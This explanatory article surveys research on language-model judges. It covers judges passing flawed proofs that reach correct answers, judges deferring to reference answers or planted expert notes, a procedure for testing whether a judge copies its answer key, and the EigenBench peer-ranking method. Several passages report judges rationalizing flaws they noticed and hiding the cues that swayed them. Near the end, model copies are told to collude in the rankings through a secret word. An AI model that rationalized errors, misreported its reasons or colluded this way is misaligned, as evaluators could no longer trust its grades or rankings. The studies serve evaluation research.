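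Every model solved at least 94.7% of the problems. Each gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. The models did much worse on flawed solutions with correct answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, caught only 25.2% of them and GPT-5 caught 51.6%, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%. (In the first version of the paper, by Sun and colleagues, the lowest rate among the six models tested was 47.9%, for GPT-5.4.) Most models recognized circular reasoning, but many struggled with shuffled steps and all did poorly on missing ones.

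For comparison, 195 American adults with at least a high-school education each solved three problems and graded nine solutions. They solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions with correct answers, a gap of about 6 percentage points. They were close to chance at detecting missing steps. The scores aren't directly comparable with the models' because people saw only grade-school problems, while the models also had harder ones. Even so, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught a larger share of the flawed solutions than people did. The study provides stronger evidence that a model's problem-solving skill is a poor guide to its grading than that people grade better than the best models.

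Whether some of the missed flaws count as errors also depends on how strict a grader should be. One question describes a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution gives 40 miles as the distance left after the first stop and 25 miles as the distance between the stops, but omits the subtraction 40 − 15. Many teachers would accept that. The rubric listed logical leaps as significant errors, but none of the six examples showed an otherwise sound solution with a missing step. Graders are less likely to disagree about circular solutions and missing premises.

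### How judges talk themselves into a pass

To see how the judges went wrong, Sun and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify each judge's written reasoning as one of two workflows. Where the developer did not release the full reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5 classified a summary instead. In *independent solving*, the judge solves the problem itself and compares its result with the candidate's. In *step tracing*, it goes through the candidate's steps without solving the whole problem first.

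Claude Haiku 5.5 also recorded whether the judge missed the flaw completely (*blind endorsement*), noticed something odd and invented a reason to accept it (*forced rationalization*), or identified the flaw and penalized it (*strict rejection*). When flawed solutions had correct answers, judges often solved the problem independently and often endorsed or rationalized the flaw.

Step tracing did not always help. One circular solution claimed that a collection of 60 vehicles must contain 20 trucks by the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra went through the solution's claims directly, but credited the candidate with an equation it never wrote and gave full marks. DeepSeek-R1 similarly assumed that the candidate in the bike trip problem had done the missing subtraction without writing it down.

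The same behavior appears outside mathematics. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a logic exercise in which a candidate combined two facts to reach a conclusion but left out the rule connecting them. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it, apparently because they filled in the missing rule themselves.

The classifications are approximate. On 100 examples that people also labeled, Claude Haiku 5.5 matched the human label for workflow 73% of the time (a kappa of about 0.45) and the human label for handling the flaw 75% of the time. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its verdict.

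The solutions with wrong answers served as a control. Rationalization largely disappeared on them, which suggests that the correct answer had encouraged it. However, these solutions contained different errors, which may have been easier to spot.

In a more direct test, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted and increased each whole-number final answer by one, leaving the reasoning unchanged. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model, so the correct answer had helped many of these solutions pass. But the new answer was itself an error, so a judge could reject the altered solution without finding the original flaw.

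Sun and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards models for correct final answers, but they did not test this.

### What helps a judge grade a proof

For a proof, the evaluator can give the judge a full reference solution, a marking scheme or both. Ma and colleagues compared these options on olympiad proofs and found that the marking scheme helped more than the solution.

*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025) tested a judge that writes its own marking scheme. Gemini 2.5 Pro first groups several reference solutions by approach and picks the group closest to the candidate's proof. It then breaks a solution from that group into steps, divides 7 points among them, and grades the proof. The paper measured agreement using *quadratic weighted kappa*, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large differences between marks more than small ones.

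On proofs from two 2025 olympiads, the judge's weighted kappa with human graders was 0.36 with no reference, 0.42 with a matching reference solution, and between 0.67 and 0.73 when it also wrote a grading scheme. Part of the benefit that Ma and colleagues measured came from judges using the same scheme as the experts, but that is less of a concern here because the judge derived its own. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain either, since averaging repeated runs of the simple grader brought no consistent improvement.

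Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, found almost no benefit from giving the judge a grading scheme. Their judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, only had to decide whether each proof was correct. With a scheme, 24% of the proofs it accepted were correct, compared with 23% without one.

| Study and measure | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
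|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues: o3's marks within one point of the experts' | 49.5% | 65.3% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| *RefGrader*, 2025 olympiads: weighted kappa | 0.36 | 0.42 | – | 0.67–0.73 |
| *RefGrader*, earlier olympiad problems: weighted kappa | 0.43 | 0.55 | – | 0.64–0.72 |
| Ospanov and colleagues: best model's weighted kappa | 0.53 | – | – | below 0.70 |
| Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues: accepted proofs that were correct | 23% | – | 24% | – |

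The different tasks probably explain part of the conflict. In *RefGrader*, even the simple grader separated complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well, but it almost never gave a mark below 3. The reference and scheme mainly helped it judge how far an incomplete proof had got, which doesn't matter for a yes-or-no verdict. The tasks can't explain all of the conflict, because the Qwen3 judge accepted so many bad proofs that it had plenty of room to improve. Changing its prompt had a much larger effect than adding a scheme. With a stricter prompt and no scheme, 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct, although it also rejected about 13% of the correct ones.

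Giving the same judge the final answer helped far more than giving it a scheme, but the task was easier. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues gave it solutions to 19 hard problems with whole-number answers, and half of the solutions ended in the right number. When they supplied the expected answer, the share of accepted solutions with the right result rose from 60% to 92%. The researchers point out that the judge then only had to compare two numbers, and the improvement doesn't show whether it could find a flaw in the reasoning.

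A stronger judge with a full solution can still accept bad proofs. GPT-5 approved 7 of 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems, although all 48 had critical errors. Adding a correct solution to the prompt did not fix this, nor did taking the majority of five verdicts.

Average marks are more reliable than individual ones. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader's average marks for 14 models with human averages and found correlations of 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Across 170 internal models, the correlation on advanced problems was 0.87. The paper still recommends human checking where individual marks must be accurate.

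### Valid solutions that take another route

A full solution is most useful when the candidate takes a similar route and the judge can follow it. Ospanov and colleagues found that some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed better with experts when they graded without a reference solution or marking scheme. When given a reference, these models often failed to follow it and made things up. The test had only 48 solutions, so the result for any one model is uncertain.

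A candidate that uses a different method from the reference solution can lose marks unfairly. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*. The reference solution factors the expression as *n*(*n* + 1) and notes that one of two consecutive numbers must be even. A candidate instead treats even and odd *n* separately. If *n* is even, both terms are even, and if *n* is odd, both are odd, so the sum is even either way. This proof is complete, but it would lose a point under a scheme that awards one for factoring.

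To address this problem, the judge prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena evaluation platform, tells the judge to match the steps of a valid alternative solution to checkpoints with the same logical role, and not to deduct points just because a step in the scheme is missing. *RefGrader* reduces the problem by choosing a reference solution that resembles the candidate's, but this works only if someone has collected such a solution. Its judge also treats a contradiction with the reference as an error, which is risky if the reference is wrong, as the physics marking with false solutions showed.

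Human graders need the same instructions as the judge. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, required its experts to give full credit to any logically complete proof, whatever its approach. A judge that strictly follows the reference would seem too harsh compared with those experts. But letting judges depart from the reference can make some of them too generous, as it did in the tests by Ma and colleagues.

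### Choosing what to ask the judge

When grading reasoning, it is sensible to start by withholding the answer key, but the judges in the Enigma study still confirmed answers without one. The evaluator can also delete the final answer from the candidate's solution before the judge sees it. The answer-changing experiment suggests this might help, though Sun and colleagues replaced the answers instead of removing them. A strong judge could still work out the answer.

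*GRACE* (2026), a dataset of legal reasoning, instructs its judge to work out its own conclusion from the statute before reading the candidate's. This should stop a persuasive answer from swaying the judge's view of the law, but the judge may check the argument less carefully if the two conclusions agree. Skipping this step doesn't guarantee a better check, however. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a judge that can't settle the answer may not be able to assess the reasoning either.

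Asking for the first faulty step gives the judge a more specific task. Under the prompt in *OPV* (2025), the judge gives the number of the faulty step and a brief reason, or −1 if every step is sound. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) has its judge check each step using only the problem and what earlier steps established. That rule should expose shuffled steps, and it would catch the canceled digits in the cycling problem if the judge also checked the method.

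The judge's reason matters because a judge can reject a bad answer for the wrong reason. A pilot for *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) used answers that cited outdated technical documents. Gemini was shown only the citation and objected to all 24 faulty answers, but it gave the right reason for only 11.

Step checking can also make a judge too strict. If it wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, a sound ten-step solution has about a 60% chance of passing (0.95¹⁰). When Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues required every step to pass, the judge accepted fewer bad proofs but rejected many more good ones. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated steps of more than 200 characters as correct about 30 percentage points less often than it should have, compared with 7 to 10 points for shorter steps. Long solutions may therefore need a second check of each alleged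 error before they lose marks.

Models trained specifically to score steps have the opposite problem: they can miss flaws when each step looks fine by itself. One such model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 93.8% of the Enigma study's solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of the flawed solutions with correct answers. When the flaw in a correct-answer solution was a missing step, it caught only 49%.

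Grading the result and the reasoning in separate calls avoids some of these conflicts. The judge of the result gets the reference answer and checks for a match. The judge of the reasoning gets the problem and the steps, but not the reference answer, and reports the first step that doesn't follow. The cycling solution would receive "correct" for its result and "invalid at step 2" for its reasoning. The evaluator has to decide beforehand how much each part counts and how many steps a candidate may leave out.

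Choosing the best of several imperfect proofs requires marking the reasoning on a scale, not just passing or failing it. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, then used different graders to pick one proof per problem. The proofs chosen by yes-or-no verdicts averaged 2.48 points out of 7. Choosing by the median of five marks, each given by a grader that could see the reference solution and marking scheme, raised the average to 4.14. This was close to the 4.62 that would have resulted from choosing by human experts' marks.

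## How to test whether a judge assesses or copies

An evaluator can test how much a judge's verdicts depend on the reference answer. The evaluator first lists everything in the prompt that could reveal the expected verdict, then has the judge grade the same answers with different references, scores each verdict against both the reference and the truth, and adds controls. With 100 questions, the main comparison takes 800 judge calls.

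### Step 1: List what could give the verdict away

Besides a reference answer, a judge can copy an earlier score, another model's label, a reviewer's note or the discussion that produced the answer. Evaluation systems often include one or more of these in the prompt. The evaluator should read one complete prompt, exactly as the judge receives it, and list every item the judge could copy.

Showing a judge a low previous score can lower the score it gives. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges rate 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers drew at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight judges scored the same texts lower on average in this condition. The drop ranged from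 0.025 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The previous score may not explain the whole drop, because the prompt added all three details together.

Old labels have a similar effect. In the same study, GPT-4.1 sorted 441 marketing messages into three compliance classes, and people had already recorded the correct class for each. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it didn't see the old label, but only 11.3% when it did. For the other 219 messages, the researchers supplied a wrong label. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly without a label, but it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them after seeing it.

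Other people's opinions can push different judges in opposite directions. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had judges rate the same answer with and without the views of six named people. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when all six views were correct and lower ones when all six were wrong. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse. Averaging over these judges could hide the effect, so the evaluator should report each judge separately. Newer judges may be less swayed by a simple claim about what most people prefer. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, a cue that most people favored the worse of two responses changed 15 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 1 to 6 in 100 for five judges from 2026.

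A judge can still defer to a supplied verdict when it has tools to check the work. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. In one case, an AI agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work. When the researchers added a false note that a domain expert had found the work unsuccessful, the judge ran similar checks and found the same records, but failed the work in deference to the expert.

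Across four judges and five datasets, one false note of this kind reversed up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it, as in the database case. Confident claims from an expert had the largest effect, but even an offhand remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about 10% of correct verdicts. A note that named a source but made no claim had no more effect than filler text of the same length.

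Where the judge doesn't need a hint, the safest course is to delete it, because warnings work unevenly. Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier results removed the average loss of accuracy on the marketing messages, but did not reduce the drop in scores on the one text that Kapetanovic and colleagues used to test the warning. Brown and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to earlier verdicts, which mostly made it less responsive to notes, whether true or false. They always wrote the note to contradict the judge's first verdict, so the note was true whenever that verdict was wrong. With the added instruction, the share of correct verdicts that a false note overturned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of true corrections that the judge accepted also fell, from 30% to 12%.

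*Value Probes* (2026), a paper on automated searches for harmful behavior in models, describes two checks for hints that are not on the list. One is to remove names and labels that reveal the purpose of the test, grade a sample again and compare the scores. The other is to delete only the candidate's work from the prompt, after which scores should fall to the bottom of the scale. If an empty answer still earns credit, something else in the prompt is responsible.

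Reading the judge's explanations is a poor substitute for these checks. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges changed their verdicts in response to labels about an answer's source or date but rarely mentioned those labels in their reasons. An explanation that cites the hint is evidence that the judge used it, but the judge may have used the hint even if the explanation doesn't mention it.

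### Step 2: Change only the reference

The evaluator next prepares two candidate answers to each question, one true and one false, and has the judge grade both under four conditions. For the question about whom Federer beat in the 2003 Wimbledon final, the answers could be "Mark Philippoussis" and "Lleyton Hewitt".

| Reference in the prompt | A copying judge accepts | An assessing judge that knows the match accepts |
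|---|---|---|
| None | (nothing to copy) | Philippoussis |
| True: "Mark Philippoussis" | Philippoussis | Philippoussis |
| Swapped: "Lleyton Hewitt" | Hewitt | Philippoussis |
| Unrelated: "volcanoes" | Neither | Philippoussis |

The condition without a reference measures what the judge can do alone. The true reference shows whether it can recognize a match. The swapped reference conflicts with the correct answer, so it shows whether the judge is copying or assessing. The unrelated reference tests for a cruder failure, in which the judge applies the reference without checking that it answers the question. For example, the judge might reject "Philippoussis" because the reference names a volcano.

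Lee and colleagues' procedure for building swapped references is a good model. They wrote both candidate answers as full sentences, so that the judge had to find the answer in the text instead of comparing two names. They kept only swaps that contradicted the judge's own answer to the question, and people checked every swap and candidate answer. Since judges in that study treated absurd and believable references differently, a new test should include both kinds and report their results separately.

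The rest of the prompt, including any instructions about strictness, should stay the same in all four conditions. Each verdict needs a fresh call so that earlier verdicts can't affect it. Running the condition without a reference twice also helps, because it shows how often verdicts change when the prompt doesn't. If 4 verdicts in 100 change, a difference of 5 between two conditions means little.

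### Step 3: Score each verdict twice

Each verdict now gets two scores, one for agreement with the reference in the prompt and one for agreement with the truth. Lee and colleagues used only the first because they wanted to know whether judges follow the reference. The second shows how much accuracy judges lose by following it.

A test could use 100 questions with swapped references, each with one true and one false candidate answer, which gives 200 verdicts. The false answer matches the reference, so a verdict agrees with the reference if it accepts the false answer or rejects the true one. The table shows five invented judges.

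| Judge | True answers rejected | False answers accepted | Score against the reference | Score against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0% |
| Knows every answer and ignores the reference | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Follows the reference on 70 questions and the truth on 30 | 70 | 70 | 70% | 30% |
| Rejects everything | 100 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | about 50 | about 50 | about 50% | about 50% |

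With swapped references, the two scores always add up to 100%, because every verdict that agrees with the reference contradicts the truth. The first two columns therefore need to appear beside them. Otherwise, a judge that rejects everything looks the same as one that guesses or one that follows the reference on half the questions. GPT-4o, for example, scored close to 50% on swapped science questions mainly because it rejected both answers.

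With a true reference, a judge's score against the reference is the same as its score against the truth. With an unrelated reference, a judge that copies rejects both the correct and the incorrect answer, so it scores 100% against the reference but 50% against the truth. A knowledgeable judge that ignores the reference scores 50% against the reference and 100% against the truth.

The judge that follows 70 of the 100 swapped references has a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 78%, using the standard Wilson formula for proportions. The interval for its score against the truth is 22% to 40%. For a judge that follows all 100, the interval extends down to 96%, so 100 questions can't rule out that it occasionally resists a swapped reference.

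These intervals are based on the 100 questions rather than the 200 verdicts because, in this example, the judge treats both answers to a question the same way, so the second verdict adds no independent information. Counting all 200 verdicts would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 63% to 76%. If a judge follows the reference on only one of the two answers to some questions, the evaluator can use a *bootstrap*, which involves drawing 100 questions at random from the set, allowing repeats, recalculating the score, and doing this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Calling the judge repeatedly on the same questions is no substitute for adding questions. Kapetanovic and colleagues collected 185,271 valid ratings but resampled their 20 tasks to calculate the uncertainty, because the ratings all concerned the same 20 texts.

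The evaluator can compare two conditions with an exact *McNemar test*, which uses only the questions whose result changed. If the reference had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely. The probability that six changes all go the same way would then be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03, and for five changes it would be about 0.06. A test with few questions can therefore detect a large effect but can easily miss a moderate one.

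**What the scores mean for each purpose.** The same result can be good or bad depending on what the evaluator needs the judge for.

| Scores with swapped references (reference / truth) | Grading candidates against a checked key | Grading where no key exists | Testing the judge's competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | Suitable, but any error in the key will pass into the marks | Undecided: look at the scores without a reference | Scores obtained with a key measure matching |
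| 70% / 30% | Risky: marks depend partly on which references the judge disputes | Undecided: look at the scores without a reference | Check which references it resisted |
| 0% / 100% | Unsuitable: the judge applies its own answers | Promising for similar questions | Good evidence that it can judge these questions |

A judge that copies the answer key when given one may still assess answers well without it. GPT-5, for example, followed nearly all the swapped references it received, but this doesn't show that it lacked the knowledge to judge the answers. Running the judge without a reference tests that knowledge directly.

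Running the judge without a reference can also explain a mixed result. Suppose the judge that followed the swapped reference on 70 of 100 questions gives the right verdict on 60 of the 100 when it has no reference. It might have followed the swapped reference on all 40 of the others and on 30 of these 60. It would then defer on 50% of the questions it can judge alone. This figure is more useful than the overall 70% to an evaluator who hopes the judge will notice errors in the key.

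### Step 4: Add controls

**A program that repeats the label.** A judge that is given the expected verdict should be compared with a program that returns that verdict. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison. Its judges decided whether messages written by AI agents leaked private information or omitted something the task required. Recruited annotators had already labeled the two messages in each item. The researchers then labeled 60 messages more carefully themselves and used those labels as the standard. The table gives average kappa with that standard for four judges, with the program in the last row.

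| Annotators' labels in the prompt | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| For the other message only | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| For both messages | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Program that returns the annotators' majority label | 0.62 | 0.39 |

With the labels in view, the judges improved from 0.45 to 0.59 on leaks, but they did no better than a program that can't read the messages (last row), so the improvement isn't evidence of better judgement. On omissions they did better than the program, which suggests that they did more than copy the labels, though 60 messages are too few to be sure. The second row is better evidence of assessing, because the judges improved without a label for the message they were grading. Tamber and colleagues also regard this setup as closer to practice, where the judge grades new messages that nobody has labeled.

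A judge that scores about the same as a program that always follows the supplied labels has not necessarily copied them. Suppose 10 of 100 labels are wrong, so the program scores 90%. A judge that departs from the label 15 times, 8 times correctly and 7 times wrongly, scores 91%. It caught most of the bad labels, but its own mistakes cancelled nearly all the gain. The evaluator should therefore count how often the judge departs from the label and how often it is right to do so.

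Agreement among judges can't replace the program, because judges agree more when they are given the same material. When Tamber and colleagues added the annotators' labels, the average kappa between pairs of judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71 on leaks. Even a grading regulation can have this effect. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, agreement among the three judges fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the regulation.

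*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* pairs a lookup program with an incomplete record of which internet standards were still in force. Four judges used the record and descriptions of the old and new standards to check whether answers cited standards that had been replaced. When the record was correct, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, but a program that only looked up the record would have caught all 48.

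The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as in force. The lookup program would catch none of these. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 with only the descriptions, but just 1 when it also had the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to 0. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not restore the lost catches. An evaluator can run the same test on a list of acceptable answers by deleting a correct one and checking whether the judge still accepts it.

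In a later run, the researchers let the judges report a conflict between the record and the evidence. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, and none of the other three judges did so for more than 3. Gemini had evidently detected many of the conflicts that its plain verdicts did not reveal. A swapped-reference test could include a similar option, but the evaluator should also run the test without it, because adding it may change the verdicts.

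**Submissions with a known score.** The three controls in the German law benchmark *GPBam*, which has 81 cases, can expose different faults.

| Control answer | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| The reference solution itself | The judge fails to recognize a match, or never gives full marks |
| The reference solution to another case | The judge rewards professional style and structure regardless of content |
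| A restatement of the case facts | The judge rewards relevant vocabulary without any analysis |

Based on the median of three judges, the first control scored 100 on every case and the other two scored 0. This suggests that the judges can mark the extremes correctly, but a copying judge would also pass all three controls. The controls also provide little evidence about how the judges mark real essays, which fall between the extremes. On the essays by Claude Opus 5, the strongest candidate, the three judges' average marks ranged from 70 to 90.

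Harder controls can fill in the middle of the scale. One is a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference or reaches the result by another valid route. Another is a copy of the reference with one decisive error, such as a reversed conclusion. A judge that checks only overall similarity to the reference will reject the correct answer and accept the flawed copy.

If the judge will ever grade without the reference answer, the evaluator should also run the controls without it. Guerra and colleagues had four judges rate known correct and known wrong answers from 1 to 5. With the reference answer in the prompt, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. Without it, they were 3.91 and 2.32, so the gap shrank from 3.30 points to 1.59. Running the controls only with the reference answer would have shown a gap about twice as large as the one the judges produced without it.

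**Matched pairs** are two test cases that differ only in the fact that decides the verdict. They can expose a judge that passes a test by following a simple rule, such as objecting to every old document. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* pairs a question whose answer cites a standard no longer in force with the same question about an earlier date, when the standard still applied. The answer is the same in both cases but correct only in the second. In a pilot, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model objected to almost every old citation, whichever date the question asked about. Its detection rate alone would have made it look like a careful judge.

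### What the verdicts cannot reveal

A judge that passes every control may still copy in ordinary use, where most references are right. A swapped reference may prompt the judge to check something it would otherwise have accepted, so the test shows how the judge resolves a conflict, and the judge may grade differently when there is none.

When a judge can't answer a question itself, it may have no view that conflicts with the reference. If it knows nothing about either tennis player, for example, the evaluator can't infer from its agreement with the reference how it would treat a reference it had reason to doubt.

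A judge may also score well against the truth because it has memorized the correct answers from a published benchmark, rather than because it examined the candidate answers. Newly written questions make this less likely, but they don't show whether the judge checked the candidate's reasoning, since judges often pass flawed solutions that have correct answers.

The results are also specific to the judge, prompt and questions tested. When the researchers added the faulty record in the pilot of the internet standards study, Claude Opus 4.5 kept 10 of the 11 catches it had made from the descriptions. In the main run, which used a different set of deleted entries, it kept 9 of 17. An evaluator who changes the judge, the prompt or the type of question should therefore run the test again.

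## Why peer rankings withhold correct answers from the judges

In a peer ranking, models answer a set of questions and judge one another's answers. The evaluator can give the better judges more weight, but if every judge has the correct answers in its prompt and follows them, all the judges return the same verdicts and the weights make no difference.

One such method is *EigenBench*, which Jonathn Chang and four colleagues at Cornell University presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They built it to rank models on traits such as kindness, which have no answer key. To check the method, they also ran it on science questions with known answers, but did not show the judges those answers.

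### Collecting the comparisons

The method needs a group of models, a set of prompts and a list of criteria, which Chang and colleagues call a constitution. One of the kindness criteria favors the response that seems to come from caring rather than a show of it. For each comparison, a program picks a prompt, two candidates and a judge. The candidates respond to the prompt without seeing the criteria. The judge, which isn't shown the candidates' names, writes a reflection on each response separately, then reads both responses with its reflections and chooses a response or declares a tie.

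The judge compares each pair in both orders. If its preference changes with the order, the program records a tie. Small judges need this precaution. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first response in both orders for 42% of pairs without the reflections and 24% with them.

This method takes a lot of compute because each comparison requires five model calls: two responses, two reflections and a verdict. Ranking eight models on kindness took about 30,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts from the forum r/AskReddit.

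### From comparisons to a trust matrix

A *Bradley-Terry model* turns wins and losses into a strength for each candidate. It assumes that candidate *j* beats candidate *k* with probability *s*ⱼ/(*s*ⱼ + *s*ₖ), and a fitting program looks for the strengths that make the observed results most likely. The Bradley-Terry-Davidson version allows for ties. It gives the three outcomes these relative weights:

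- *j* wins: *s*ⱼ
- *k* wins: *s*ₖ
- tie: *λ*√(*s*ⱼ*s*ₖ), where *λ* reflects how readily the judge declares ties.

If the strengths are 4 and 1 and *λ* is 1, the stronger candidate's weights are 4 for a win, 1 for a loss and 2 for a tie. It therefore wins 57% of comparisons, loses 14% and ties 29%.

*EigenBench* lets a candidate's strength depend on the judge. Each candidate *j* has a list of numbers *v*ⱼ, its *disposition*, and each judge *i* has a list *u*ᵢ of the same length, its *lens*. The strength of candidate *j* for judge *i* is *s*ᵢⱼ = exp(*u*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ), where the dot means to multiply the matching numbers and add the results.

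Suppose one candidate has the disposition (1.39, 0) and another has (0, 1.39). A judge with the lens (1, 0) gives them strengths of about 4 and 1, while a judge with the lens (0, 1) gives them 1 and 4. The model can therefore represent two judges who rank the candidates in opposite orders. The numbers come from the fit and have no meaning assigned in advance.

With only one number per model, judges could differ only in how strongly they held the same view and how readily they declared ties. Chang and colleagues tried several list lengths and kept the one that best predicted comparisons left out of the fit. That length was often equal to the number of models.

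The next step is the *trust matrix* *T*, which has a row for each judge and a column for each candidate. Its entries are

*T*ᵢⱼ = *w*ᵢⱼ / Σₗ *w*ᵢₗ, where *w*ᵢⱼ = *s*ᵢⱼ + ½*λ*ᵢ Σₖ √(*s*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢₖ)

and the second sum covers every candidate *k* other than *j*. This is the model's estimate of how often judge *i* would choose candidate *j*'s response as the best of the whole group, with two-way ties broken at random. In the example with strengths of 4 and 1, the judge's row is (5/7, 2/7), or 0.71 and 0.29: each candidate's wins plus half the ties.

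### Weighting each judge by its own score

A plain average of the rows would give every judge the same weight. *EigenBench* instead weights each judge by the score it earned as a candidate:

*t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *t*ᵢ*T*ᵢⱼ, or *t* = *tT* for short.

The scores are defined in terms of themselves, so the program starts with equal weights, averages the rows of *T* using those weights, uses the result as the new weights and repeats until the numbers stop changing. The final scores, *t*, are the left eigenvector of *T* with eigenvalue 1. Since every entry of *T* is positive, exactly one set of scores adding up to 1 satisfies the equation.

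Chang and colleagues also describe the scores as the result of models taking turns as judge. Each judge picks the model whose answer it rates highest as the next judge, and *t*ⱼ is the share of time model *j* spends as judge.

Take three invented models.

| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
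| Plain average | 0.467 | 0.283 | 0.250 |
| Final scores *t* | 0.507 | 0.275 | 0.218 |

The first round gives the plain average. Using those numbers as weights gives (0.497, 0.277, 0.227) in the second round, and the scores soon settle at the values in the last row. C loses most from the weighting because it favors its own answers but the others rate it poorly, so its ratings end up with a weight of 0.218 instead of a third.

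The order stays the same here, but weighting can change the winner. Suppose A's row is (0.55, 0.35, 0.10), B's is (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and C's is (0.05, 0.60, 0.35). The plain average puts B ahead of A, by 0.450 to 0.367. The weighted scores put A ahead, by 0.463 to 0.404, because C's high rating of B now has little weight. This is an improvement only if C is a poor judge. The matrix can't show whether it is, since C has a low weight only because A and B rate its answers low.

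### Where the weighting comes from

The idea is much older than language models. According to *Axioms for Centrality* (2013), the earliest known version is by Seeley, who scored each child in a group based on the scores of the children who liked them. Similar methods later ranked sports teams and, with Google's PageRank, web pages.

*EigenBench* adapts a 2003 method for file-sharing networks, where some users passed off fake files as real ones. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina had each user rate every download as good or bad. For each user's ratings of another, the method subtracts the number of bad ratings from the number of good ones, replaces negative results with zero, and divides by the rater's total so that each rater's scores sum to 1. It then weights those scores by the rater's own reputation, on the premise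 that users who are honest about their files are probably honest in their ratings too.

*EigenBench* relies on the judges' skill rather than their honesty. It assumes that models whose behavior fits the criteria better are also better at judging whether other models' behavior fits them. Chang and colleagues doubt that this holds for every trait. They think kind models are probably better at recognizing kindness, but plainspoken models may be no better at recognizing plain speech.

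The raters in the two settings also have different evidence. Someone who downloads a fake song finds out by playing it, so the ratings contain information from outside the network. A language-model judge usually has no such check and can rely only on what it learned in training.

Users of a file-sharing network can also conspire to praise one another. To counter this, Kamvar and colleagues assigned a fixed share of every rater's trust to a few users known to be honest. *EigenBench* can use human judges in the same way, which adds outside opinion without showing the models any correct answers.

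Chang and colleagues also tested collusion among models. They told up to five copies of one model to use a secret word in their answers and to favor any answer containing it. The copies' scores rose quickly as more were added, but the scores of three models without the instruction barely changed relative to one another. The copies didn't always follow the instruction, and the researchers expect that copies that followed it more reliably would dominate the ranking once they became a majority.

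### The GPQA test

GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, each with four options. Chang and colleagues used 448 of them and chose 15 models whose GPQA accuracy ranged from 31% to 84% on an online leaderboard.

Each model first answered the questions as a candidate. If two candidates gave the same letter, the program recorded a tie. Otherwise, a third model had to choose between the two letters without seeing the answer key. There was no constitution, because the only criterion was which answer was right. The method was otherwise the same as for kindness.

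| True rank | Model | GPQA accuracy | Score *t* | Peer rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grok 3 Mini | 84.0% | 0.0737 | 3 |
| 2 | Qwen3 235B | 77.5% | 0.0756 | 2 |
| 3 | Kimi K2 | 75.8% | 0.0681 | 8 |
| 4 | Qwen3 Next 80B | 72.9% | 0.0758 | 1 |
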